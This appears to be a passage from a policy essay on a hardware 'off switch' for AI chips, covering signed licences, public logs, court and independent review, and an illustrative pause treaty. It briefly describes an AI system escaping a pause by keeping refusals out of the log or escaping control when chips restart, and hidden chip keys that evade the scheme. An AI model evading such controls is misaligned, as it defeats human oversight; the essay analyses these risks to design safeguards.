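In Certificate Transparency, the harmful act is issuing a certificate, which leaves an entry, whereas the most drastic act in the soft pause is to sign nothing. If all three bodies stopped signing, the log would end with the previous week's permission, whether they had stopped deliberately or a cyberattack had taken them offline. If only two published their signatures, readers could see which body was missing but not why.

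The agreement could require each body to publish a decision every week, either a signature or a signed refusal. A refusal would state the legal ground, the reasons and the date of the next decision. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar rule for court orders, under which a judge makes an entry for every decision on a surveillance request, including refusals.

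The chips can't enforce this duty, because they stop whether a body publishes a refusal or publishes nothing. The custodians of a release code could enforce it by treating ten days without a permission or a signed refusal as a malfunction and publishing the code. No pause could then continue without a public refusal. But someone who wanted to end a justified pause, or an AI system trying to escape one, might trigger the release by keeping refusals from reaching the log. The bodies should therefore have several ways to publish, and the custodians should try to contact them before releasing the code.

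A regular entry would give an earlier warning. Each body could publish a short signed message at noon every day, even when it had nothing to report, and a missing message would raise an alarm. Certificate Transparency already has a similar rule for log operators, whose latest signed root must never be older than a set limit. Three bodies would publish 1,095 messages a year, so if one in a thousand failed to arrive for harmless reasons, people would have to investigate about one false alarm a year, which seems manageable.

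If chips are licensed individually, a key holder could ignore a chip owner's request for a licence and then claim that it never arrived. Certificate Transparency lets anyone submit a certificate to a log. If chip owners could likewise log their own requests, everyone could see which ones had gone unanswered.

### Keeping the reasons secret

A detailed log could do harm, because entries for individual licences would reveal how many chips each company was running, and the reasons given for a pause might describe a dangerous technique that others could copy.

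American courts have a similar problem with orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't learn of them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts then forget about many of the orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. Official surveillance statistics give only totals, so nobody can use them to check a particular order.

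Frankle and colleagues propose that judges publish a commitment to each order, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the judge hashes the order together with a long random number and puts the hash in the log. Nobody can read the order from the hash, and the random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses. When the secrecy period ends, the judge releases the order and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash, so the judge can't substitute a different order.

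In one proposed system, a police agency would give a zero-knowledge proof that its demand to a company matched an order to which a judge had cryptographically committed, without revealing either document. This would make it harder to repeat the fraud of a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to keep an eavesdropping scheme running for about a year.

The other tool lets courts publish totals without revealing any individual judge's count. A judge who had issued seven orders could split that number into 52, −30 and −15 and send one part to each of three courts. Each court would add up the parts it received from all the judges, and adding the three sums would give the national total. The actual design uses twelve appeals courts, and in a test it added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in less than 20 seconds.

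*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, applies similar methods to secret law, including the work of the American surveillance court. A log of this kind could have revealed in 2006 that a secret interpretation of Section 215 existed, even if its content stayed hidden.

For a compute pause, the refusal, its legal ground and its end date could be public immediately. The evidence could stay secret under a commitment for, say, two years, while reviewers with security clearance read it straight away.

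But Frankle and colleagues assume that judges will make the required entries, whereas the holders of an off switch are the people the log is supposed to check. A body could commit to its evidence and then refuse to reveal it. To prevent this, it could give the evidence and the random number to custodians at the start, though each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge that technology alone can't make a log match real events. If an agency and a company collude, the company can hand over data without either of them recording it. Unlogged use would be harder with AI chips, because they would not run without a logged permission. That safeguard covers only permissions, so a false reason logged for a refusal would look the same as a true one.

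### False reasons and hidden keys

A public log can prevent a body from changing its story unnoticed. If the body cited an imminent danger in March and a commercial dispute in June, anyone could compare the two entries. But the log can't show whether the danger was real. Someone outside the body has to examine the evidence and have the power to act on it.

A log also can't reveal a second key. A government with influence over a chip designer or factory could get it to add a hidden circuit that accepts signatures from another key without proof of publication. That government's chips could then keep running during a pause, and the public log would show no sign of it.

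Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1 percent of chips had the hidden circuit, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But a government might need only 1,000 altered chips out of a million, and the same sample would then include one only about 26 percent of the time. If those chips all went to one military data centre, inspectors would be much more likely to find one by sampling there than at the factory.

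## Review by courts and independent bodies

An outsider who checks the key holders' reasons for a pause may depend on them for information, or even for the job.

### Kinds of reviewer

Suppose once more that an energy minister wants to close petrol stations. The law could require a judge to approve the order first, or an inspector to report on it a year later. The judge can prevent an unjustified closure but has to rely on forecasts. The inspector can study what happened, but only after drivers have gone without petrol. It also matters whether the minister can dismiss the reviewer, which files the reviewer may read, and whether a critical verdict reopens the petrol stations or only harms the minister's reputation.

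| Reviewer | Who appoints and dismisses | What the reviewer sees | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | The chief justice assigns federal judges, whom only Congress can remove from the bench | Secret applications, usually from the government alone | Mostly before use | Refuse, or demand changes |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president appoints with the Senate's consent, and has dismissed members | Classified files | Mostly after | Report |
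| Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | The home secretary appoints | Classified files | After | Report |
| Canada's emergency inquiry | The cabinet appoints | Cabinet papers, but not legal advice | After | Report |
| Canada's federal courts | The cabinet appoints, but removal takes a vote of Parliament | Evidence from both sides | After | Declare a use unlawful |
| UN Ombudsperson | The secretary-general appoints | Whatever governments agree to share | After | Recommend, with effect unless governments overturn it |

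### The board that assessed bulk phone records

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines American counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records, the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

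Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme, more than a year before a federal appeals court agreed. The other two dissented, arguing that the board had defined usefulness too narrowly because the records could also help investigators decide which leads to drop.

In a court brief published by the Brennan Center, members of Congress later described the report as instrumental. But the board could only make recommendations, and bulk collection continued until November 2015.

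### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the White House told Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not resign, so Trump, who had nominated both in 2018, dismissed them. They sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members to conduct official business, so it could not open or close projects, according to The Record, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

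The law that created the U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board does not say whether the president may dismiss its members. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia inferred from the board's structure and function that Congress had meant to protect them from dismissal, and ordered their reinstatement. In July the D.C. Circuit put that order on hold in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It held that Congress must state such a protection clearly. Courts had occasionally inferred one for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises.

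In June 2026 the Supreme Court made independent agencies much easier for a president to control, ruling six to three that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the commission's executive power, such as issuing binding rules and suing companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has no such power over private parties, so Congress might still be able to pass a statute explicitly protecting its members from dismissal. The board members' own case appears to have been undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board.

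The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as another way to limit a president's control, because an agency with too few members can't act. This could restrain a regulator, but for a watchdog it can increase the president's control, because a president who wants less oversight can remove members or leave seats empty. *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (The Intercept, 2017) reported that in December 2016 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was already preparing to work without a quorum because of vacancies. The board then lost its quorum and did not regain one until October 2018.

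In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff issued a report that largely praised the law but warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely and missing threats. The earlier board's Democratic majority had recommended that agencies get a court's approval before reading Americans' communications, as Tucker reported at the time. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismissed the new report as the work of one member. The board replied that it was following rules for staff reports adopted by a full board in 2024.

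The warning about missed threats may be right, since the number of searches had fallen steeply. But in 2026 the board had nobody left to write a dissent, whereas the 2014 and 2023 reports both included dissents, which let readers see the arguments on each side.

### The surveillance court's approval rate

From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03 percent. Critics often cite this as proof that its judges approve whatever the government wants.

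The approval rate leaves out changes made before a judge decides. The government normally submits a draft a week in advance, and the court's lawyers point out problems. Suppose the government drafts 100 applications. The lawyers say that five will fail and 20 need changes, so the government withdraws the five and corrects the 20. The judges then approve the remaining 95. The approval rate is 100 percent, even though the review led the government to withdraw or correct a quarter of its drafts.

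The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does change some of the government's surveillance requests. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told the Senate that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months. Fuller statistics are now available. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It approved 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 entirely.

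Revisions show that the judges read the applications, but not that the applications were accurate. In 2009 Walton learned that only 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers on an NSA alert list met the standard the court had set almost three years earlier. He then made the agency seek approval before most searches of its phone records, a restriction that lasted about six months. The court had depended on the government to disclose the problem.

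The same weakness appeared when the FBI wanted to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges approved the surveillance four times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal investigator with access to the FBI's files, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The inspector general then checked 25 other applications against their supporting files and found apparent errors in all of them, though many were minor.

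### Outside advisers

In an ordinary case the defence would look for such errors, but the targets of secret surveillance don't know about the hearing. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 therefore created a panel of outside advisers with security clearance. The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless it decides that an adviser isn't appropriate.

Advisers clearly influenced the court's yearly review of Section 702 in 2018. In these reviews, the court must either approve the government's procedures or order it to correct them, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching for Americans were inadequate, and the court agreed, finding that the rules violated both the statute and the Constitution. A higher court upheld the statutory ruling in 2019, and the FBI had to start recording which searches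 concerned Americans. Nobody could have measured the later fall in searches without those records.

Advisers are less useful for finding factual errors, because the court rarely appoints them for applications about one person and they mostly see the government's version of the facts. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment to involve them in more cases and give them more information, but the House and Senate never agreed on the bill that contained it.

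### Britain's independent reviewer

Britain gives a similar task to one person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who works part-time and is usually a senior barrister. The reviewer can read secret documents and question police and intelligence officers. The reviewer reports to the home secretary, who must put the report before Parliament but need not follow its recommendations.

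An anti-terrorism law passed in 2000 let the police search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. Lord Carlile, who reviewed the law from 2001 to 2011, repeatedly criticised the police in his reports for overusing this power. In the year to March 2010 they still carried out 101,248 such searches, none of which led to an arrest for terrorism. The home secretary suspended the power in July 2010, only after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that it violated the right to privacy.

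Carlile's successor, David Anderson, had more success. In 2015 he recommended that judges approve interception warrants, which ministers then signed alone, and Parliament adopted a version of this in 2016. Parliament had ordered his review in a surveillance law that expired at the end of 2016, so legislators had his report when they had to act.

Molloy and colleagues recommend that combination of a deadline and a review. A reviewer alone does not guarantee it, since Britain also had a reviewer during the poorly attended renewal debates that the University of Birmingham describes.

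### Canada's emergency of 2022

In early 2022, lorry drivers and others protesting against Covid rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks, while separate protests closed border crossings. On 14 February the government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned certain protests and made banks freeze accounts without a judge's approval, according to *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling* by the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that sued. The police cleared Ottawa within a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

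The act requires an inquiry after every emergency. The cabinet appointed a judge, Paul Rouleau, who heard dozens of witnesses, including Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, and read confidential cabinet papers. The government refused to show him the legal advice behind its decision. In February 2023 Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the legal threshold. He said he had reached this view reluctantly and that reasonable people could disagree.

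The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, finding the 2022 invocation of the Emergencies Act unreasonable, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its decision in January 2026. The appeals judges noted that Canada's Parliament had used "narrowly defined terms" to prevent a repeat of earlier abuses, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The Act required both a threat to national security, as the intelligence service's statute defines it, and a national emergency that the provinces and existing laws could not deal with. The judges found neither, according to Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal upholds finding of no emergency*. The police had cleared protests elsewhere under ordinary law, and Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* describes the events in Ottawa as a local affair.

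Rouleau and the courts disagreed mainly about how much freedom the cabinet had to interpret the threshold. The intelligence service had not found a security threat that met the statutory definition, though its director supported using the act. Rouleau accepted that the cabinet could consider a wider range of information and reach its own view. The appeals court accepted that the cabinet may choose whether to use the act once the conditions exist, but refused to defer heavily to the cabinet on whether those conditions existed.

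The government won on some points about constitutional rights, as its law firm, McCarthy Tétrault (2026), noted. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which is defending the ruling. The government accuses the lower courts of judging with "20/20 hindsight", The Canadian Press reports in *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). This concern is reasonable, because Richard Mosley, the judge who first ruled against the government, admitted that he had more facts and time than the cabinet and might have made the same decision in its place.

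### What a late verdict is worth

The emergency lasted nine days, and the first ruling came 23 months after it ended. The banks had long since unfrozen the accounts, so the ruling came too late to help the account holders when they needed the money.

The ruling could still restrain the next cabinet, which would know that a blockade is not enough to justify emergency powers if the police can clear it under ordinary law. The government seems to expect this, since it would otherwise have had little reason to keep appealing for years over powers it no longer uses. A ruling can also support claims for compensation.

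These benefits would be smaller for an AI pause, because a precedent matters most when officials are likely to use a power again, and a government might use an off switch only once. A two-year pause could also bankrupt companies before a court ruled on it. Slow court review has already meant that American importers had to pay unlawful emergency tariffs for about a year.

Courts can rule faster if the law sets a deadline. In France, a judge must normally decide an urgent claim about a fundamental freedom within 48 hours. In January 2016, during the state of emergency, the country's highest administrative court used this procedure to suspend a man's house arrest because the evidence that he had been watching a possible target was too weak. He had already been confined for about two months, but the emergency lasted almost two more years, so the decision also served as a warning to officials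 to check their evidence in later cases.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organizations linked to Al-Qaida and, more recently, ISIS. Every country must freeze their assets and ban them from travelling. At first, people on the list could not appeal to an independent body. A committee of the Council's 15 members had to agree unanimously to remove a name, so the government that had proposed the name could keep it on the list indefinitely.

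Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was on the UN sanctions list from October 2001. He challenged the European Union regulation that froze his assets there. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his rights by not telling him the evidence against him or letting him answer it. The court could not change the UN list, but it could stop the EU from enforcing it. If other courts did the same, the sanctions would not be enforced everywhere.

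In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, usually interviews the person concerned, and judges whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The UN committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review. The European Court of Justice ruled for him again in 2013 because the EU had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him.

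Originally the Ombudsperson could only offer observations, and removal still required unanimity. The Council changed this in 2011, so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Council. In the office's first decade, governments never overturned a recommendation to remove a name.

The following table uses totals from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) and its 2016 and 2021 reports. Each period's figure is the difference between consecutive totals.

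| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| July 2016 to early 2021 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Early 2021 to 2024 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Total | 102 | 71 | 70% |

The high share in the early years suggests that many old listings had little evidence behind them. The share may have fallen later because the weakest listings had already gone, or because the Ombudsperson had become more cautious. The figures can't show which, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply.

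Governments can withhold secret evidence from the office, and people on most other UN sanctions lists can't use it. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018 to 2021, complained that his consultant's contract did not make him properly independent. According to the United Nations, the office's mandate needs regular renewal, although the sanctions have no end date. A permanent member could therefore veto the renewal and leave the sanctions in force, as Russia did with the panel on North Korea.

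### Protections with evidence behind them

Sceptics argue that governments choose friendly reviewers, hide the facts from them and dismiss any who cause trouble. The cases here support the last two complaints better than the first. A home secretary appointed Carlile, who criticised the police, and Trump had nominated the two members he later dismissed. Rouleau's verdict favoured the cabinet that appointed him, but he also published the weaknesses in its case, so a favourable verdict alone is poor evidence that a reviewer serves the government.

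Dismissal is a more serious danger, and a duty to explain it does not protect reviewers enough. In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. In September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. Judges such as Mosley and Walton could rule against the government without risking their jobs. The reviewers of an AI off switch would need similar security, including funding that the key holders don't control.

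Reviewers need more than access to secrets if one side selects the documents, as the surveillance court shows. The inspector general found the errors in the Page applications by going through the FBI's own files. Reviewers of a pause should likewise be able to search the key holders' records themselves. They should also hear from someone assigned to argue against the pause, just as the court heard opposing arguments from its advisers in 2018.

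The best-supported protection is to give a reviewer's verdict automatic consequences. The FBI changed its records when a court could withhold approval, while the British police carried on despite years of critical reports. The UN reform is especially relevant to an AI agreement because it gave an international reviewer influence without making governments accept an international court. Under a similar rule, a pause would end 60 days after the reviewer recommended ending it, unless all three key-holding bodies voted to continue. But if the reviewer was wrong, a single body could end a necessary pause by not voting to continue it, and the chips might be running again before anyone could correct the mistake.

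## A mandate for a compute pause, tested against past expansions

A reviewer can hold key holders only to the limits in their mandate, and most proposals for pausing AI leave out several important limits. These omissions are becoming more pressing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

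### What the proposals say about their own limits

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause button as temporary. An expert panel would regularly revise the amount of training computation that triggers it. But a regulator could also refuse a chip's licence because of who was using it or new export controls. A government could therefore repurpose the button by changing its export rules.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that opposes building superintelligent AI under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Existing models could keep running. The United States and China would form an executive council, and both would have to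 agree to every decision. Since the agreement has no end date, either country could keep the ban in force by refusing to relax it, as with the reverse veto in the Security Council.

Some of the draft's smaller rules are stricter. The director-general of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A government that attacked a data centre under the agreement would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The council would review the attack, but either country could probably block a finding against itself because the council needs consensus.

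In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment end. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training computation, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

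| Limit | Buterin | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One to two years intended, but not enforced | Unlimited | Five years, or seven with an extension |
| Renewal | Missing | Missing, except for emergency changes | By agreement among governments |
| Withdrawal | Missing | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large AI clusters | Four months' notice |
| Purpose | Preventing catastrophic damage, with nobody named to judge the danger | Preventing superintelligence | Reducing the risks of advanced AI |
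| Publication | Signatures only, and optional | Statements about attacks; other disclosures are up to the director-general | Missing |
| Review | Missing | A conference every three years, but the US and China decide | A new organization proposes when to relax the limit |

Other proposals of 2026 differ mainly in how they would end. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could disable the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. This switch, unlike Buterin's, would be selective by design. Lifland and colleagues suggest an American pause on improving the most capable models until the government has rules under which training can resume. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A Senate bill described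 in Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

### An illustrative mandate

The following mandate is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. It assumes a treaty among 20 countries, and all its numbers are examples.

1. Chips: the treaty covers only AI chips made for data centres and defines them by their performance.
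2. Action: three international bodies sign a weekly permission that is identical for every chip, and a chip runs if any two of them sign. The only thing they may do in an emergency is withhold that signature. They may not charge for it or attach conditions.
3. Trigger: the bodies must find in writing that an AI system threatens mass loss of life and that ordinary measures cannot contain it.
4. Length: a pause lasts 90 days. The member countries, not the key holders, can renew it up to seven times, for a maximum of 720 days. Renewal takes 11 votes the first two times, 12 the next two, 14 the next two and 16 the last time. A new pause soon afterwards needs as many votes as the last one had reached.
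5. Publication: each body logs a signature or a reasoned refusal every week.
6. Review: an outside reviewer with a fixed term can search the bodies' files. If the reviewer recommends ending a pause, it ends after 60 days unless 16 countries vote to continue.
7. Release: nine custodians hold shares of the release codes, and any five can publish a code if a pause passes its deadline.
8. End date: the authority expires after ten years. A pause already under way may finish its 90 days, but nobody may renew it.

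### An extension for a continuing threat

If the key holders say on day 720 that the danger remains and refuse to sign, no vote can extend the mandate, because it has a fixed maximum length. Five custodians must publish the release code, and owners must enter it into their chips. El Salvador's state of emergency has no maximum length, so its legislature could keep extending it by large majorities.

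The votes matter earlier in the pause. Any ten countries could block the first renewal, and any five could block the last.

The member countries could amend the treaty before day 720. They could also close data centres under their own laws, as England's lockdowns relied on a permanent health law. The maximum therefore restrains the key holders and a bare majority of countries much better than it restrains 20 determined governments. It also works only if five custodians are willing to defy powerful people who sincerely believe that releasing the chips is dangerous.

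### An exemption for a favoured state

If two of the bodies wanted to keep one country's military chips running, they would have to publish a signature that restarted everyone else's as well. The chips enforce this themselves. But chips with a hidden second key, or without the trusted circuit, would keep running during the pause.

An exemption for hospitals would be much harder to refuse. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else the director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. The illustrative mandate has no exceptions, so a pause would also stop a hospital's diagnostic model running in a data centre. If engineers built a way to exempt hospitals into the chips, governments could use it to exempt an army. Hospitals could keep essential models on small machines outside the scheme,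 but this would cost more and wouldn't work for the largest models.

### Use as a trade sanction

The common signature also prevents the bodies from stopping only one country's chips in a trade dispute. They could still threaten a general pause, or prolong one, to win a concession. They would have to publish a false reason for the pause, and to stop them, the reviewer would have to expose it and enough countries would have to vote against renewal. This could take months, and the target might give in first. If the bodies made the threat privately and never carried it out, nothing would appear in the log.

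Governments may also use chokepoints to obtain a pause agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. The aim is safety, but a country that joined under such a threat would have reason to suspect the switch was another means of pressure. The mandate would not prevent ordinary export controls, so one country could still deny another replacement chips.

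### Extension to smaller chips

Buterin expects that the annoyance of going online every week would keep the scheme away from consumer devices. Some evidence supports this. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One games console would have to connect to the internet every 24 hours, then dropped the requirement within two weeks after customers protested. But those customers could buy a rival console, whereas a law covering every new laptop would leave buyers no alternative. Microsoft's Office subscriptions also need to connect about once a month already, and most people hardly notice.

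A laptop could fetch the weekly signature in the background, so its owner would notice only when this failed. If one laptop in a thousand missed its signature each week, a billion laptops would produce a million lockouts, which would certainly cause protests. Designers could avoid most of these lockouts with monthly licences or a grace period. Annoyance is therefore a poor safeguard, because it would diminish as the system improved.

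The law and the hardware are stronger barriers. Under the illustrative mandate, the key holders can't change which chips the treaty covers, because that requires an amendment ratified by every country. Existing small chips also lack the necessary circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that new mechanisms would take about four years to spread once developed, which would probably apply to consumer devices too. A government could add a software check sooner, but skilled users could remove it.

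Officials would have a serious technical argument for extending the scheme anyway. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and accept that the limit might have to fall to eight. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. After five years it would be about a fifteenth of a chip, less than the computing power of a good gaming computer.

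Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable, and they want to restrict AI research partly to avoid it. The illustrative mandate does not restrict research, so its members would have to either accept a switch that covers less of the danger each year or extend the switch to home computers.

### A requirement that outlives the mandate

When the authority expires after ten years, the chips will still need signatures to run. If the three bodies kept signing, they would keep their power without any legal basis, but if they closed down, every chip in the scheme would stop. To prevent both outcomes, the custodians must publish a second code that permanently removes the signature requirement, unless manufacturers have built a reliable end date into the chips.

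The bodies could also start a pause on the last day of the authority. That pause would end within 90 days, whereas the grandfather clause for Section 215 has no end date.

The custodians can't stop a government from passing a new law that requires its companies to buy licensed chips. France did something similar when it moved emergency powers into ordinary law. Manufacturers could also restore the licensing requirement through a firmware update, which owners might install to keep receiving security fixes. With an end date, the government would at least have to justify the new requirement openly.

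### If the danger outlasts the pause

These limits could be disastrous if the danger were real and lasting. Congress can restore a surveillance power after an attack, but if an AI system escaped human control when the chips restarted, it might be too late to restore the pause. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but warn it might not be enough.

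However, a compute pause alone could not contain the danger for decades, no matter how long it legally lasted. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, that would offset a 90 percent cut in available computing power in about 2.1 years (3²·¹ ≈ 10) and a 99 percent cut in about 4.2 years. In practice, the offset would probably take longer because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

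The treaty could allow an extra year if, say, 18 of the 20 national legislatures approved it. The extension would help in a real emergency, but governments would soon treat 720 days as a target they could negotiate. Legislatures would also have to start the approval process months before the deadline, when the evidence might still be unclear.

Another option is to end the pause when AI becomes safe enough, rather than on a fixed date. Finke considers progress in safety research and other preparations a more accurate guide to the risk than a date, but harder to verify. Companies would try to satisfy the wording of any test, whether or not their systems were safe. If the test were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident. A year without accidents while most chips were switched off would also be little evidence of what would happen once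 they were back on.

A gradual restart seems the best reply. After 720 days, chips could run existing models but not train larger ones, and governments could then raise the training limit in steps, as Finke suggests. People would regain most AI services while training, the main source of new danger, stayed under control. But a gradual restart would not help if the dangerous model already existed. It would also require inspectors, or chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use, and it would give officials more discretion than a switch with only one permitted action.

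Buterin argues that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and a fixed deadline might help maintain that urgency. But diplomacy may not move so fast. The 1991 START nuclear arms treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Governments that wait for a pause before drafting a longer agreement would probably run out of time.

### Waiting for the end

A known end date also affects what companies do during the pause. Finke warns that developers who expect the pause to end could spend it preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal decision. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. If companies kept expanding their capacity at that pace during a two-year pause, the first training run afterward could use 16 times as much computation as the last one before it.

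Voting every 90 days makes the end of the pause less predictable, but gives lobbyists seven decisions to influence. It also makes planning harder for businesses that have done nothing dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let their council cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would prevent much of the stockpiling. But the cap would extend the authority from chips in use to chips not yet made, and would raise prices for everyone.

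### Whether the switch would be too slow

The votes and the outside review come after a pause has begun, so they don't delay its start. The need for two bodies to agree does delay it, and so does the weekly licence, because chips could keep running for up to seven days after the last signature. An AI system that spreads in hours could do enormous damage in that time.

Daily licences would shorten the wait to a day at most. They would also create more chances for an accidental stoppage, but the two-out-of-three rule makes each one much less likely. If each body independently fails to sign one time in a thousand, at least two will fail on the same day about three times in a million. The probability of an accidental stoppage would then be about 0.1 percent a year, compared with 14 percent when chips need weekly signatures from all three. A single cyberattack could still disable several bodies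 at once, and a data centre would have only a day to repair a broken connection.

Even a day may be too long, so governments would need other measures for the first few hours. Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could already make American companies slow their most advanced work, with almost no preparation. The treaty could also let any one of the three bodies order data centres to shut down for a week while the others decided what to do. But one frightened or dishonest official could then stop much of the world's AI, and some operators might ignore the order. To discourage misuse, a body that used this power should lose it until the member countries voted to restore it, much as Lido's committee could use its GateSeal only once.
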